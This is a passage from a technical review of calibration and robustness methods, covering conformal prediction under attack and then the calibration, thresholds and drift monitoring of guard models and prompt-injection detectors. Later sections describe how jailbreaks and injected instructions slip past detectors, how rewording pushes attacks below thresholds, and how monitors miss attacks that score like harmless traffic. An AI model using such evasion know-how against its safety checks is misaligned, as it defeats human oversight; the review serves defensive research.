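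On three other datasets, Emde and colleagues compared the method only with the original networks, so extra training may explain part of the gains here too. At a radius of 1, training on ECE attacks lowered the approximate worst-case ECE from 0.602 to 0.497 on SVHN, from 0.605 to 0.531 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.480 to 0.438 on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing photographs. On ImageNet, the best variant lowered it only from 0.661 to 0.642.

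Even the improved guarantees are weak at larger radii. A system that reports a confidence of 0.5 for every prediction has an ECE of at most 0.5 and a Brier score of 0.25 under any attack. At a radius of 1, the networks trained on ECE attacks had a worst-case ECE of 0.471 and Brier score of 0.249, which is hardly better. At a radius of 0.05, the worst-case values of 0.10 and 0.09 are much more useful. Real attacks may do far less harm than the bounds allow, since the bounds are calculated for the worst possible network.

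Networks with better certified accuracy tended to have better certified calibration at small radii, but worse certified calibration at large radii. Emde and colleagues suggest that a large gap between the top two scores makes the predicted class easier to certify but also encourages overconfidence.

### Sets of classes instead of scores

Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty by returning a set of classes. It guarantees that the set contains the true class at a chosen rate, called the coverage. Split conformal prediction, the usual version, needs a trained classifier and a calibration set:

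1. Record the score that the classifier gives to the true class of each calibration example.
2. Choose a threshold near the bottom of these scores. For 90% coverage with 99 examples, take the tenth-lowest score.
3. For a new input, return every class that scores at least the threshold.

If the new input comes from the same source as the calibration examples, its true-class score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The set misses the true class only if that score is below the threshold, which means it takes one of the ten lowest places. This happens at most 10% of the time. In general, for a permitted error rate $\alpha$,

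$$P\left(y \in C(x)\right) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where $C(x)$ is the set for input $x$. Suppose the threshold is 0.10 and a photograph gets scores of 0.70 for dog, 0.20 for wolf and 0.06 for fox. The set is then dog and wolf.

The guarantee does not require calibrated scores or an accurate classifier. A poor classifier gives the true class low scores more often, which lowers the threshold and makes the sets larger. Coverage also differs from calibration, since 90% coverage does not determine the probability of each class in a set.

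Coverage is an average over inputs. Suppose the prediction sets contain the true class for 95% of easy inputs and 70% of hard ones. If 80% of inputs are easy, overall coverage is 90%. If a natural shift makes half of all inputs hard, coverage falls to 82.5% without any attack.

An attacker can make a prediction set miss the true class by pushing that class's score below the threshold. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) report in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* that very small perturbations reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's coverage to nearly zero.

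### Restoring coverage under attack

Smoothing can restore the guarantee if the threshold is lowered. In the example, suppose the scores and the threshold of 0.10 come from a smoothed classifier with $\sigma = 0.5$. A class that scores 0.10 on the clean image scores at least $\Phi(-1.28 - 0.5) = 0.037$ after any perturbation of length up to 0.25. A threshold of 0.037 therefore keeps the 90% coverage under every such attack. The set for the photograph now also includes fox, so it is less specific.

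Cullen and colleagues' objection about already altered images is weaker here, because the lower threshold works for both clean and attacked images and the system does not need to distinguish them. An attacker can still enlarge the set by raising the scores of wrong classes, but smoothing also limits this. In the example, a class can enter the set only if its score on the clean image was above about 0.011.

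The remaining assumption is that the clean images come from the same distribution as the calibration images. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski acknowledge that their guarantee has no established link to robustness under distribution shift.

### Reducing the number of noisy copies

Earlier robust methods often used around 10,000 noisy copies per image. Using fewer copies requires a larger allowance for sampling error, which adds classes to the prediction set. On ImageNet, the best earlier method returned all 1,000 classes when Zargarbashi and Bojchevski tested it with 2,000 copies and a 90% coverage target.

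Their method, BinCP, turns each noisy copy's score into a yes-or-no answer:

1. Fix a share $p$, such as 60%.
2. Find the highest score threshold $\tau$ for which enough calibration examples have at least a share $p$ of their noisy copies scoring the true class at $\tau$ or higher.
3. Compute how far the share $p$ could fall under attack. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a radius of 0.25, 60% could fall to $\Phi(0.25 - 0.5) = 40\%$.
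4. For a new image, return every class that scores at least $\tau$ on at least 40% of the noisy copies.

Step 3 is the single certificate in the paper's title. Older methods had to compute a separate bound for each calibration or test image. Yes-or-no answers also need a smaller allowance for sampling error, which BinCP adds to the shares in steps 2 and 4. On CIFAR-10, BinCP produced small sets with about 150 copies, whereas the best earlier method's sets grew considerably with fewer than 2,000. BinCP also gave smaller sets on ImageNet, where Zargarbashi and Bojchevski ran their main comparison at 85% coverage. At a radius of 0.02, BinCP's sets were half the size of those from a method that traces the possible outputs through every layer of the network.

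Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, introduce RCP1, which uses only one noisy copy per image. RCP1 applies the smoothing bound to the coverage itself. It adds noise once to each calibration and test image and runs ordinary conformal prediction with a higher coverage target. If the target is $t$, coverage under attack is at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(t) - R/\sigma)$. To guarantee 90% coverage with $\sigma = 0.5$ and a radius of $R = 0.25$, the user sets the target to $\Phi(1.28 + 0.5) = 96.3\%$.

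The chance of coverage varies between images, and the proof applies the bound to each image's own chance over the random noise. Because the bound is a convex function, its average over images is at least its value at the average chance.

With one noisy copy of each input, RCP1 produced sets about as large as BinCP's with 64 to 128 copies. Using one copy saves a lot of time with big models. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested a pipeline in which a diffusion model removes the noise from each copy before a vision transformer classifies it. Processing 5,000 ImageNet images took less than three minutes with one copy per image and almost six hours with 128.

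In exchange, RCP1 gives a weaker guarantee than BinCP. Under BinCP, if the set for a clean image contains the true class, the set for any perturbed version does too, apart from sampling error. RCP1's guarantee holds only on average over fresh noise, and an attacker who knows the noise in advance can break it. RCP1 can also give the same image different sets on different runs, so an attacker allowed to resubmit a perturbed image could keep trying until the set omits the true class.

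Larger radii require many calibration examples. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a radius of 1, guaranteeing 90% coverage requires raising the target to 99.95%. With fewer than about 1,900 calibration examples, conformal prediction can reach that target only by returning every class.

Zargarbashi and colleagues also applied the idea to street scenes, where the system marks the parts of an image that may show a car. They required it to miss at most 15% of car pixels on average. Cars covered 5.4% of the images. The system marked 8.3% without protection and 11.0% with protection up to a radius of 0.06. For pedestrians, who covered only 1.6% of the images, the marked area grew from 18.9% to 25.2%. The protected system missed only 8% of car pixels and 11% of pedestrian pixels, so it marked more of the image than it needed to meet the 15% limit.

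### Calibrating on attacked images

A simpler approach, which needs no certificates, is to attack the calibration images before choosing the threshold. The attack lowers the true-class scores, so the threshold falls and the prediction sets grow. Qian and Xing (2025) studied this approach in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, using MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet with a target of 90% coverage.

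If the attacks on the calibration and test images are equally strong, the two sets are comparable again and ordinary conformal prediction works. In practice, the defender doesn't know how strong the attack will be. Qian and Xing therefore accept coverage between 88% and 92% and ask which attack strengths keep it in that range. They attacked the calibration images with changes of 8/255 or 16/255 per pixel, and the test images with changes within 6/255 of that. For a given attack on the test images, a stronger attack on the calibration images gave higher coverage. Coverage stayed in the accepted range for a band of test attack strengths around the calibration strength. In their theory, the width of this band does not depend on the calibration strength, but in the experiments it was wider at 16/255.

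Someone who needs at least 90% coverage could calibrate at the strongest attack they expect and accept larger sets than necessary under weaker ones. But this protects only against the attack used for calibration. Qian and Xing used a single-step attack throughout, and a multi-step attack of the same size could lower the true-class scores further. Like Tomani and colleagues' noisy calibration images, the method replaces an unknown change with one the defender can produce.

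Adversarial training made the sets much smaller under attack, because the network kept giving the true class a high score. Changing the threshold could restore coverage for a less robust network, but the classifier's robustness still affects how informative the sets are.

Qian and Xing also report that an early smoothing-based method lost its coverage in preliminary tests on CIFAR-100 with changes of 8/255 per pixel. This does not necessarily contradict the method's theorem, because such changes can have a Euclidean length of 1.74 or more, and Qian and Xing do not state the radius for which they built the sets.

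### Cheaper approval of predictions

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reduces the computation needed to certify a predicted class by replacing the full smoothing certificate with a test that may be wrong at a limited rate. The test, ProxC, approves a prediction if the predicted class scores above a threshold on one noisy copy of the input. An approval is false if a perturbation has changed the prediction.

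The calibration needs a few hundred clean images without labels:

1. Run the full smoothing certificate on each image, and note which predictions it cannot certify.
2. Add noise once to each image, and record the score of its predicted class.
3. Choose the lowest threshold at which few enough of the images are both uncertified and above the threshold.

To keep false approvals under attack below 5% at a radius of 0.14 with $\sigma = 0.5$, the permitted share in step 3 is $\Phi(-1.64 - 0.28) = 2.7\%$. At a radius of 0.75, it falls to 0.08%, less than one image in 500. Because the calculation also counts the unseen test image as one extra error, a calibration set of 500 images then cannot support any approvals. This probably explains why the basic method has no result at that radius.

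The table gives results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, in per cent of all images.

| Radius | Full certificate, approved | Full certificate, approved and correct | ProxC, approved | ProxC, approved and correct | ProxC, false approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.8 | 60.0 | 72.9 | 56.8 | 4.2 |
| 0.14 | 70.1 | 56.1 | 56.1 | 48.5 | 2.3 |
| 0.25 | 64.9 | 53.6 | 46.3 | 41.7 | 1.3 |
| 0.50 | 54.7 | 47.6 | 29.0 | 28.0 | 0.3 |

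The last column appears to count every approval that the full certificate would have refused, since it is above zero even at a radius of 0, where no prediction can change. If so, harmful approvals are rarer than the column suggests.

The full certificate runs the network 2,000 times per image. This version of ProxC uses 51 runs, 50 to determine the predicted class by majority vote and one for the approval, which reduces the total by a factor of 39. Running the full certificate whenever ProxC does not approve a prediction can increase the number of approvals. At a radius of 0.14, this combination approved 72.4% of predictions, but it averaged 829 runs per image, a reduction of only a factor of 2.4.

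The 5% limit is on false approvals as a share of all inputs, so when ProxC approves 56% of inputs, up to 9% of those approvals could be false. The limit is an average over typical clean images and may not hold for every class. Zargarbashi and colleagues assume that the attacker perturbs images but does not choose which ones the system receives. An attacker who could choose them could concentrate on images that ProxC approves too readily. The researchers suggest the method for uses that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate.

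ProxC was also tested on a language model that sorts news articles by topic, against an attacker who inserts tokens. With one inserted token, the full certificate held for 89.3% of predictions and ProxC for 70.7%. These shares fell to 61.8% and 23.9% with three tokens, and to 14.6% and 4.5% with five. Rewriting a single sentence can easily take more than five insertions, and then neither certificate applies.

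## Scores of safety classifiers for language models

A guard model scores user prompts to a language model, or the model's responses, as safe or unsafe, so that an application can block the unsafe ones. Its inputs shift as ordinary users bring new topics and wording, while attackers write jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers past a model's safeguards.

### Guard models on ordinary prompts and jailbreaks

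*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests nine open guard models. Three versions of Meta's Llama-Guard, two of Nvidia's Aegis-Guard, and WildGuard classify both prompts and responses, while MD-Judge and two HarmBench classifiers handle only responses. All nine are language models fine-tuned to answer with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". Their scores are a softmax over the logits of the two answer words alone.

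On standard test sets, the average ECE for prompts ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama-Guard. For responses it ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for one of the HarmBench classifiers. Most of the models were overconfident. ECE also varied widely between test sets. For the first Llama-Guard, it was 9.0% on a moderation set from OpenAI and 68.1% on a set of 239 harmful prompts. False alarms can't occur on a set with no harmless prompts, so a high ECE there mostly reflects harmful prompts that the model confidently classified as safe.

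Jailbreaks made prompt scores much less calibrated but had little effect on the calibration of response scores. For the six models that classify both prompts and responses, the average ECE for prompts rose from 21.1% on standard sets to 50.8% on a set of jailbreaks, while for responses it fell from 22.4% to 20.5%. Liu and colleagues suspect that jailbreak prompts differ more from ordinary prompts than the resulting responses differ from ordinary responses. This is plausible, since an attacker can disguise a request, but a harmful answer usually has to contain the harmful content.

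One of their jailbreak results, an ECE of 34.9% for WildGuard on the prompts, is hard to reconcile with the rest. They also report an F1 score of 92.8% on these prompts. The F1 score is $2h/(2h + e)$, where $h$ is the number of harmful prompts flagged and $e$ is the number of errors of either kind, so WildGuard misclassified at most 13.4% of the prompts. Overconfidence alone can't produce an ECE above the error rate, so WildGuard would have to be very underconfident on many jailbreaks, although it was overconfident elsewhere.

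The score a classifier gives a response can depend partly on the prompt. When Liu and colleagues replaced every response with a single space, Llama-Guard 3 still gave "safe" an average score of 0.63 after safe prompts and 0.16 after unsafe ones. Calibration also depended on which language model wrote the responses. WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% for responses from Qwen and 37.3% for those from Koala, but each group had only about 60 responses, and chance alone can produce a sizeable ECE in such small samples.

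### What the calibrators achieved

Liu and colleagues tried three calibration methods. They fitted the first, temperature scaling, on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that includes harmless ones with alarming wording. The other two come from research on biases in language models and need no labels.

Contextual calibration estimates a guard model's bias from its scores on an input without content. Given a single space as the prompt, Llama-Guard 3 scores "safe" at 0.905 and "unsafe" at 0.095. The method divides every prompt's scores by these values and rescales them to sum to 1. A prompt with scores of 0.80 for "safe" and 0.20 for "unsafe" gets new scores of 0.30 and 0.70, which changes the verdict from safe to unsafe. Batch calibration works the same way but divides by the average scores of a batch of unlabelled inputs.

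The table gives the ECE in per cent, averaged over the models that handle each kind of text.

| Calibrator | Standard prompts | Standard responses | Jailbreak prompts | Jailbreak responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1 | 21.3 | 50.8 | 20.3 |
| Temperature scaling | 20.5 | 19.8 | 49.1 | 18.1 |
| Contextual calibration | 21.5 | 26.4 | 43.9 | 24.6 |
| Batch calibration | 25.7 | 21.4 | 54.2 | 17.9 |

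Temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted to XSTest, helped only slightly in all four columns, even the first, which includes XSTest. It can make a classifier less confident about an attack it missed but can't change the verdict. In a further test on WildGuardMix, a temperature fitted to 100 examples from the same source worked better than the one fitted to XSTest.

Contextual calibration did best on jailbreak prompts, but probably for the wrong reason. With two classes, it multiplies every input's odds of being unsafe by the same factor, as the label-shift correction does. The factor is 0.905/0.095 = 9.5 for Llama-Guard 3 and 199 for WildGuard, which scores a blank prompt as 99.5% safe. WildGuard was probably flagging almost everything after this change, since its ECE fell from 6.3% to 0.1% on the set of 239 harmful prompts but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's set, where 69% of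 the prompts are harmless.

The "defensive" version of Aegis-Guard scores a blank prompt as only 29.4% safe, so contextual calibration lowers its unsafe scores. After calibration, its ECE on jailbreak prompts rose from 40.4% to 54.5%. The method seems to reduce calibration error on harmful prompts when it makes a model flag more of them, and to increase it when the model flags fewer.

Batch calibration has a related weakness, because it treats a high average unsafe score as bias even when most of the batch is harmful. On a test set of 100 harmful prompts, it raised the ECE of Llama-Guard 3 from 7.6% to 24.9%.

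### Missed attacks with scores near zero

Prompt injection attacks target applications that read documents, emails or web pages. The attacker hides an instruction in the text to divert the language model from its task. Biswas (2026) tested three released detectors of these attacks in *Confidently Wrong*: ProtectAI-v2 and the 86-million and 22-million-parameter versions of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2.

Biswas set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 399 harmless prompts, and used the same threshold for every other test. The direct attacks in the table come from the same collection as the harmless prompts. The document attacks are instructions, inserted into emails and tables, that either add harmful content or change what the model does. All values except the thresholds are percentages.

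| Detector | Threshold | Direct attacks missed | Harmful content in documents missed | Changed behaviour in documents missed | Jailbreaks missed | Harmless documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.028 | 54.8 | 65.0 | 69.3 | 13.6 | 39.7 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | 0.004 | 53.2 | 21.7 | 69.3 | 1.0 | 14.5 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22M | 0.021 | 83.7 | 90.0 | 96.7 | 8.3 | 2.7 |

Biswas measures how confidently a detector misses attacks using severity, the average of $1-p$ over the missed attacks, where $p$ is the score for "attack". Severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 in every case with at least ten misses, however many attacks the detector missed. This means the detectors scored the missed attacks as almost certainly harmless.

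Much of this result follows from the thresholds. A missed attack must score below the threshold, so a threshold of 0.004 guarantees a severity above 0.996. Biswas acknowledges this and adds that the missed attacks scored about 0.001 to 0.007 on average, below the thresholds by factors of 2 to 30. Severity would be more informative for a detector with a higher threshold.

Many systems send uncertain cases to a person or a slower model, but these missed attacks scored so low that a rule selecting scores between 0.1 and 0.9 would select none of them. In tests on two language models, the attacks that the detectors missed succeeded about as often as those they caught. Biswas also found that automatic rewording could push more attacks below the thresholds, though the rewording often stopped the attacks from working.

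### How a small average error hides missed attacks

Rare misses barely change a pooled ECE, which is computed over attacks and harmless inputs together. Each of the $N$ inputs can add at most $1/N$ to the ECE, so $m$ missed attacks add at most $m/N$. Ten confident misses among 10,000 inputs add at most 0.001, even if those ten are the only attacks and the detector catches none of them. Adding more harmless inputs lowers this limit without making the misses any less severe.

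The actual effect can be even smaller. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 inputs have a score of 0.001, including the ten attacks. The frequency of attacks at that score is 10/9,000 = 0.0011, so the scores are almost perfectly calibrated. If an attacker sends 500 such attacks instead of ten, the frequency rises to 0.053, and a score of 0.001 is far too low.

Biswas found an example of this dilution in the larger Prompt-Guard-2. On 60 attacks with harmful content and 778 harmless documents, its pooled ECE was only 0.062, but its ECE on the attacks alone was 0.907. Attacks made up 7.2% of the inputs, and 7.2% of 0.907 is 0.065, so the missed attacks could account for nearly all of the pooled error.

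The second number is the average distance between the scores and 1, because the set contains only attacks. It is therefore not a calibration error in the usual sense. A detector that gave all 838 inputs a score of 0.072 would be perfectly calibrated on the mixture, but its error on the attacks would be 0.928, slightly worse than Prompt-Guard-2's. The attack-only error also increases when a detector separates attacks from harmless inputs poorly, which calibration can't fix. The error is worth reporting because users of a guard model care about missed attacks, but a high value doesn't mean that a calibrator would help.

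Biswas tested whether a better threshold would help by setting new ones that flagged 1% of the harmless documents. ProtectAI-v2 then missed 99.3% of the attacks that change the model's behaviour, and the larger Prompt-Guard-2 missed 96.0%. The original thresholds had caught more attacks only because they also flagged far more harmless documents. Both detectors ranked the inputs badly, with AUCs of 0.42 and 0.63.

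A general language model, Qwen2.5-7B, was much better at ranking attacks above harmless documents when Biswas used its probability of answering "yes" as the score. Its AUC was 0.91, but it missed 80.5% of the attacks at a threshold set on the original prompts. That threshold flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents, so a lower one could catch more attacks within the 1% limit. Biswas calls this purely a calibration failure, but doesn't report how many attacks a new threshold would catch. An AUC of 0.91 doesn't guarantee good detection at a false-positive rate of 1% or less.

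### Training a guard model to predict a probability

Guard models usually learn from texts labelled as safe or unsafe. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, instead train one to predict the probability that a response will turn out unsafe, given only its first few tokens. They construct the training targets by sampling:

1. Have a language model write the first 5 to 15 tokens of its response to a harmful prompt.
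2. Sample 16 different continuations from that point.
3. Classify each completed response with a judge model, and take the share that is unsafe as the target $c$.
4. Train ProbGuard to predict $c$ from the prompt and from the 50 most probable tokens at each step of the response so far, with their probabilities.

If 4 of the 16 continuations are unsafe, $c$ is 0.25. For a prediction $\hat c$, the training loss is

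$$-\left[c \log \hat c + (1-c)\log(1-\hat c)\right]$$

which is smallest at $\hat c = c$. A single target is imprecise, since a true risk of 0.25 produces targets with a standard deviation of about 0.11. These sampling errors should largely average out over many training examples.

The table gives results after the first ten tokens of Qwen3-8B's responses to three sets of prompts. The Brier score here is the mean squared difference between the prediction and the sampled share. Qwen3Guard-stream is a guard model designed for unfinished responses.

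| Guard model | PKU, Brier | PKU, ECE | WildGuard, Brier | WildGuard, ECE | SEval, Brier | SEval, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard 3 | 0.401 | 0.420 | 0.254 | 0.253 | 0.365 | 0.358 |
| Qwen3Guard-stream | 0.115 | 0.098 | 0.117 | 0.100 | 0.254 | 0.242 |
| ProbGuard | 0.014 | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.026 | 0.056 | 0.054 |

ProbGuard had a lower Brier score than all 13 alternatives in every combination of three language models and three prompt sets, and the lowest ECE in eight of the nine.

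The comparison favours ProbGuard because it was the only method trained on this kind of target, produced by the same judge model. Many of the alternatives estimate whether the text written so far is unsafe, and the first ten tokens of a response may be harmless even if the rest probably won't be. Fitting a calibrator to the other methods' scores on the same targets would have been a fairer test, but the paper reports no such test.

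The new targets seem to explain most of the gain. In one experiment, ProbGuard received only the tokens, without the probabilities of the alternatives. On PKU with Qwen3-8B, its Brier score was then slightly worse, at 0.016, and its ECE slightly better, at 0.018.

ProbGuard's probabilities also depend on which responses its judge classifies as unsafe. The judge's labels matched PKU's on 94.3% of responses. GPT-5, which Huang and colleagues tested as an alternative, classified as unsafe 41% of the responses labelled safe. A guard model trained on GPT-5's judgements would predict much higher risks for the same responses.

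Huang and colleagues also tested ProbGuard against six kinds of jailbreak. The share of successful attacks on Qwen3-8B fell from 54% to 0.8% on one set of requests and from 38% to 0.7% on another. Both results are for a single threshold, and they don't measure whether ProbGuard's probabilities stay calibrated under attack or how many harmless responses it would stop.

### Scores that stand for a false-positive rate

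A security team may want its scores to reflect false-positive rates rather than probabilities. Suppose a detector checks a million harmless messages a day and flags 0.1% of them, or 1,000 messages. If it also catches 100 attacks, 9% of the flagged messages are attacks. If it catches 10,000, 91% are. A calibrated probability would have to change with the number of attacks, but the false-positive rate stays the same because it depends only on harmless messages.

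In *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, Berlin (2026) builds a calibrator on this idea for Cisco. Berlin argues that attacks change quickly and are hard to collect, while harmless traffic is plentiful and changes more slowly. Security teams also retrain their detectors often, and each new version can produce different scores. A team can keep its thresholds if a given score corresponds to the same false-positive rate in every version.

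The calibrator fixes the score at 0.10 for a false-positive rate of 10%, 0.30 for 1%, 0.50 for 0.1%, 0.70 for 0.01% and 0.85 for 0.001%. Blocking every input that scores above 0.50 should therefore block one harmless input in a thousand, but a score of 0.50 does not mean that an input has a 50% chance of being an attack.

Fitting requires only harmless inputs:

1. Run the detector on $n$ harmless inputs and sort their raw scores from highest to lowest.
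2. Label the $k$-th highest score with the false-positive rate expected if it were the threshold, which is about $k/n$. A small correction gives $(k-0.3175)/(n+0.365)$.
3. Interpolate between these points to find the raw score for any false-positive rate.
4. Replace each raw score by the fixed score for its rate, interpolating on a logarithmic scale.

With 10,000 harmless inputs, the tenth-highest raw score corresponds to a rate of about 0.1% and becomes roughly 0.50. A rate of 0.3% is about halfway between 1% and 0.1% on the logarithmic scale, so a raw score with that rate becomes 0.40. The map never reverses the order of two inputs, so it doesn't make the detector better at finding attacks.

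Low rates require a lot of data. To estimate a rate $p$ to within a relative error $r$ with 95% confidence, one needs about

$$n \approx \frac{4}{r^2 p}$$

harmless inputs. For a rate of 0.1% and an error of 25%, that is 64,000 inputs, and for 0.01% it is 640,000.

Berlin tested the method on credit-card transactions with a simple fraud detector, using 59,706 legitimate transactions to fit the calibrator and another 139,315 to check it. The relative error was at most 2.3% for target rates from 10% down to 0.1%, and 7.2% at 0.01%. At a target rate of 0.1%, the measured rate was 0.1005%.

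Some of this accuracy is luck. Berlin's formula implies that 59,706 transactions should determine a rate of 0.1% only to within about 26%, and a rate of 0.01% only to within about 82%. Just 13 transactions in the test set exceeded the threshold for 0.01%, which is compatible with a true rate between 0.005% and 0.016%. Berlin also mentions that 24 calibration transactions tied for the highest score, so no threshold could produce a rate between 0 and 0.04% on that set. This conflicts with the reported result at 0.01%.

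The test also provides little evidence about guard models. Berlin split one set of transactions at random, so the legitimate transactions used for fitting and testing came from the same distribution. It is harder to know how stable harmless traffic is in practice, and Berlin lists changes in that traffic as a limitation.

### When harmless traffic changes

A fixed threshold can have very different false positive rates on different kinds of text. In the table of prompt-injection detectors, ProtectAI-v2's threshold flagged 1% of harmless prompts, 39.7% of harmless documents, and 46% of harmless prompts that contained words typical of attacks.

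In *Beyond AUROC* (2026), Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues found the same problem in detectors that look for jailbreaks in a language model's internal signals. They set thresholds for a false-positive rate of 5% on 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then applied these thresholds to harmless prompts from real chatbot users. On one set of real prompts, a detector called MTK wrongly flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could explain rates up to about 9%. On a second set, the false-positive rate exceeded 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and language model.

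MTK uses some Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text, which probably lowered its scores on other Dolly prompts and widened the gap. That can't be the whole explanation, because the rate also rose for detectors that don't use Dolly. Thresholds transferred better between the two sets of real prompts, which supports a weaker version of Berlin's premise, that harmless traffic may be stable enough if the calibration data come from real users.

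Setting MTK's threshold on real prompts brought its false-positive rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but it then caught fewer attacks. With Llama-2, its average detection rate over 12 kinds of jailbreak fell from 96.5% to 57.0%, because the higher rate had depended on flagging too many harmless prompts.

Averages also hid kinds of attack that the detector almost always missed. With Llama-3, MTK had an AUC of 0.918 for one kind of jailbreak but caught only 0.2% of it. This can happen when nearly all the attacks score just below the threshold. For example, if 8% of harmless prompts score above every attack and the other 92% score below them all, the AUC is 0.92, but a threshold with a 5% false-positive rate catches none of the attacks. With Llama-2, detection of the same kind of jailbreak rose from 11.4% to 100% when the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore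 recommend reporting the detection rate for each kind of attack at a stated false-positive rate.

### When the language model changes

A threshold can also stop working when the traffic stays the same. Some guards are probes that read the internal activations of the language model they protect, so an update to that model changes their inputs. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) replaced the language model but kept the prompts, probe and threshold the same.

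Thresholds were set for a false-positive rate of 1% in 18 combinations of update and dataset. The rate at least doubled in ten of them and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUC changed little, from 0.917 to 0.911. In the case where the rate fell, detection of harmful prompts dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%, again with little change in AUC.

Eight of the ten increases came from the first half of the study, where most updates turned a base model into one trained to follow instructions. Among updates to models that mostly already followed instructions, only three of nine cases changed this much. The two halves also used different prompt formats, so the type of update may not be the only reason for the difference. Still, someone who keeps the same guard through routine updates will probably see fewer failures than the first half suggests.

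A small shift in all the scores is enough to cause such a failure. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution, a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If an update raises the mean by one standard deviation and widens the spread by 20%, the threshold is only (2.33 − 1)/1.2 = 1.11 new standard deviations above the new mean, and the false-positive rate rises to 13%. The AUC hardly changes if the scores of harmful prompts shift in the same way.

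Shire and Kim turned this calculation into a check that needs only stored harmless prompts. It identified 91.8% of the cases in which the rate had at least doubled or halved, and correctly ruled out such a change in 89.8% of the others. A check based on changes in AUC identified only 1.9% of the changed cases. Counting how many stored prompts score above the old threshold worked about as well as the calculation, identifying 93.6% of the changed cases and correctly ruling out a change in 88.6% of the others.

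Recalibrating the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the average false-positive rate to within 2% of its target in all nine cases tested. This supports Berlin's practice of recalibrating every new version. But recalibrating doesn't restore lost detection. In the worst case above, 35.1% of harmful prompts exceeded the new threshold, compared with 39.6% before the update.

The stored prompts also need protection. When ten of the 1,000 were harmful prompts with very high scores, the new threshold was above the score of every harmless prompt, and the probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

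### Noticing a shift during use

Recalibration helps only if someone notices that it is needed. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, monitors the scores as they arrive, without labels. The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of the same size from normal use. Its test statistic is the largest difference between the two cumulative distributions:

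$$D = \max_x \left|F_{\text{recent}}(x) - F_{\text{reference}}(x)\right|$$

If 90% of the reference scores but only 55% of the recent ones are below 0.5, $D$ is at least 0.35. To choose the alarm threshold, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams without a shift and took a value that only 3% of them exceeded.

Leong tested four safety classifiers on five kinds of shift, including paraphrased, multilingual and deliberately altered harmful prompts. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. The monitor detected the shift in 86.8% of 800 runs, counting only runs in which it also raised no alarm on a matching unshifted stream. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came after 39.7 shifted inputs on average. The monitor raised false alarms on 2.0% to 9.5% of unshifted streams, depending on the classifier. False alarms were 5.4 times as frequent on more varied traffic unless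 Leong recalibrated the monitor, so it too depends on stable harmless traffic.

The shifts in these tests were easier to detect than most real ones, because the stream changed abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. If attacks make up only 5% of the traffic, they change the expected difference between the distributions by at most 0.05. Two samples of 100 scores from the same distribution differ by more than 0.19 about one time in 20, so the monitor would usually miss this change. It would also miss any number of attacks that score like harmless inputs, as Biswas's confident misses did. Many obvious attacks, however, would set off the alarm even if the classifier handled them well. As Leong notes, the experiment measures how well the monitor detects a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy.

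Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, try to monitor errors more directly. They train two small probes on a safety classifier's internal activations to estimate the probability that its verdict is wrong. One probe handles "safe" verdicts, where an error means missing harm, and the other handles "unsafe" verdicts, where an error means blocking something harmless. They then calibrate each probe separately with Platt scaling. On unshifted test data, the estimates had an ECE of 0.011 to 0.014.

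Sandoval and Topcu also used these estimates to correct verdicts. Reversing every verdict with an estimated error probability above 0.5 improved overall accuracy for all three classifiers on both datasets, in the best case from 78.7% to 92.0%. It caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items the classifiers had missed. The probes can correct verdicts because they use information that the original scores leave out. The reference verdicts came from a language model applying a written policy, but the results generally also improved with human labels.

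For monitoring, they count how often the estimates indicate a likely error, separately for safe and unsafe verdicts. A running total grows when this happens more often than in normal traffic, and triggers an alarm when it passes a limit. Monitoring only the block rate would miss harmful requests that the classifier lets through. If it normally blocks 50 of 1,000 requests and 100 additional harmful requests get through, the number blocked stays at 50 and the block rate falls slightly. The probe for safe verdicts may still flag some of the 100 as probable errors.

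Sandoval and Topcu tested the monitor by gradually adding harmful material from ten categories left out of the probes' training. It raised an alarm in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5% added material. The added material came from an ordinary dataset and was not written to deceive the classifier or the probes. If an attack led the classifier to answer "safe" and the probes to treat that answer as correct, the counts would not change.
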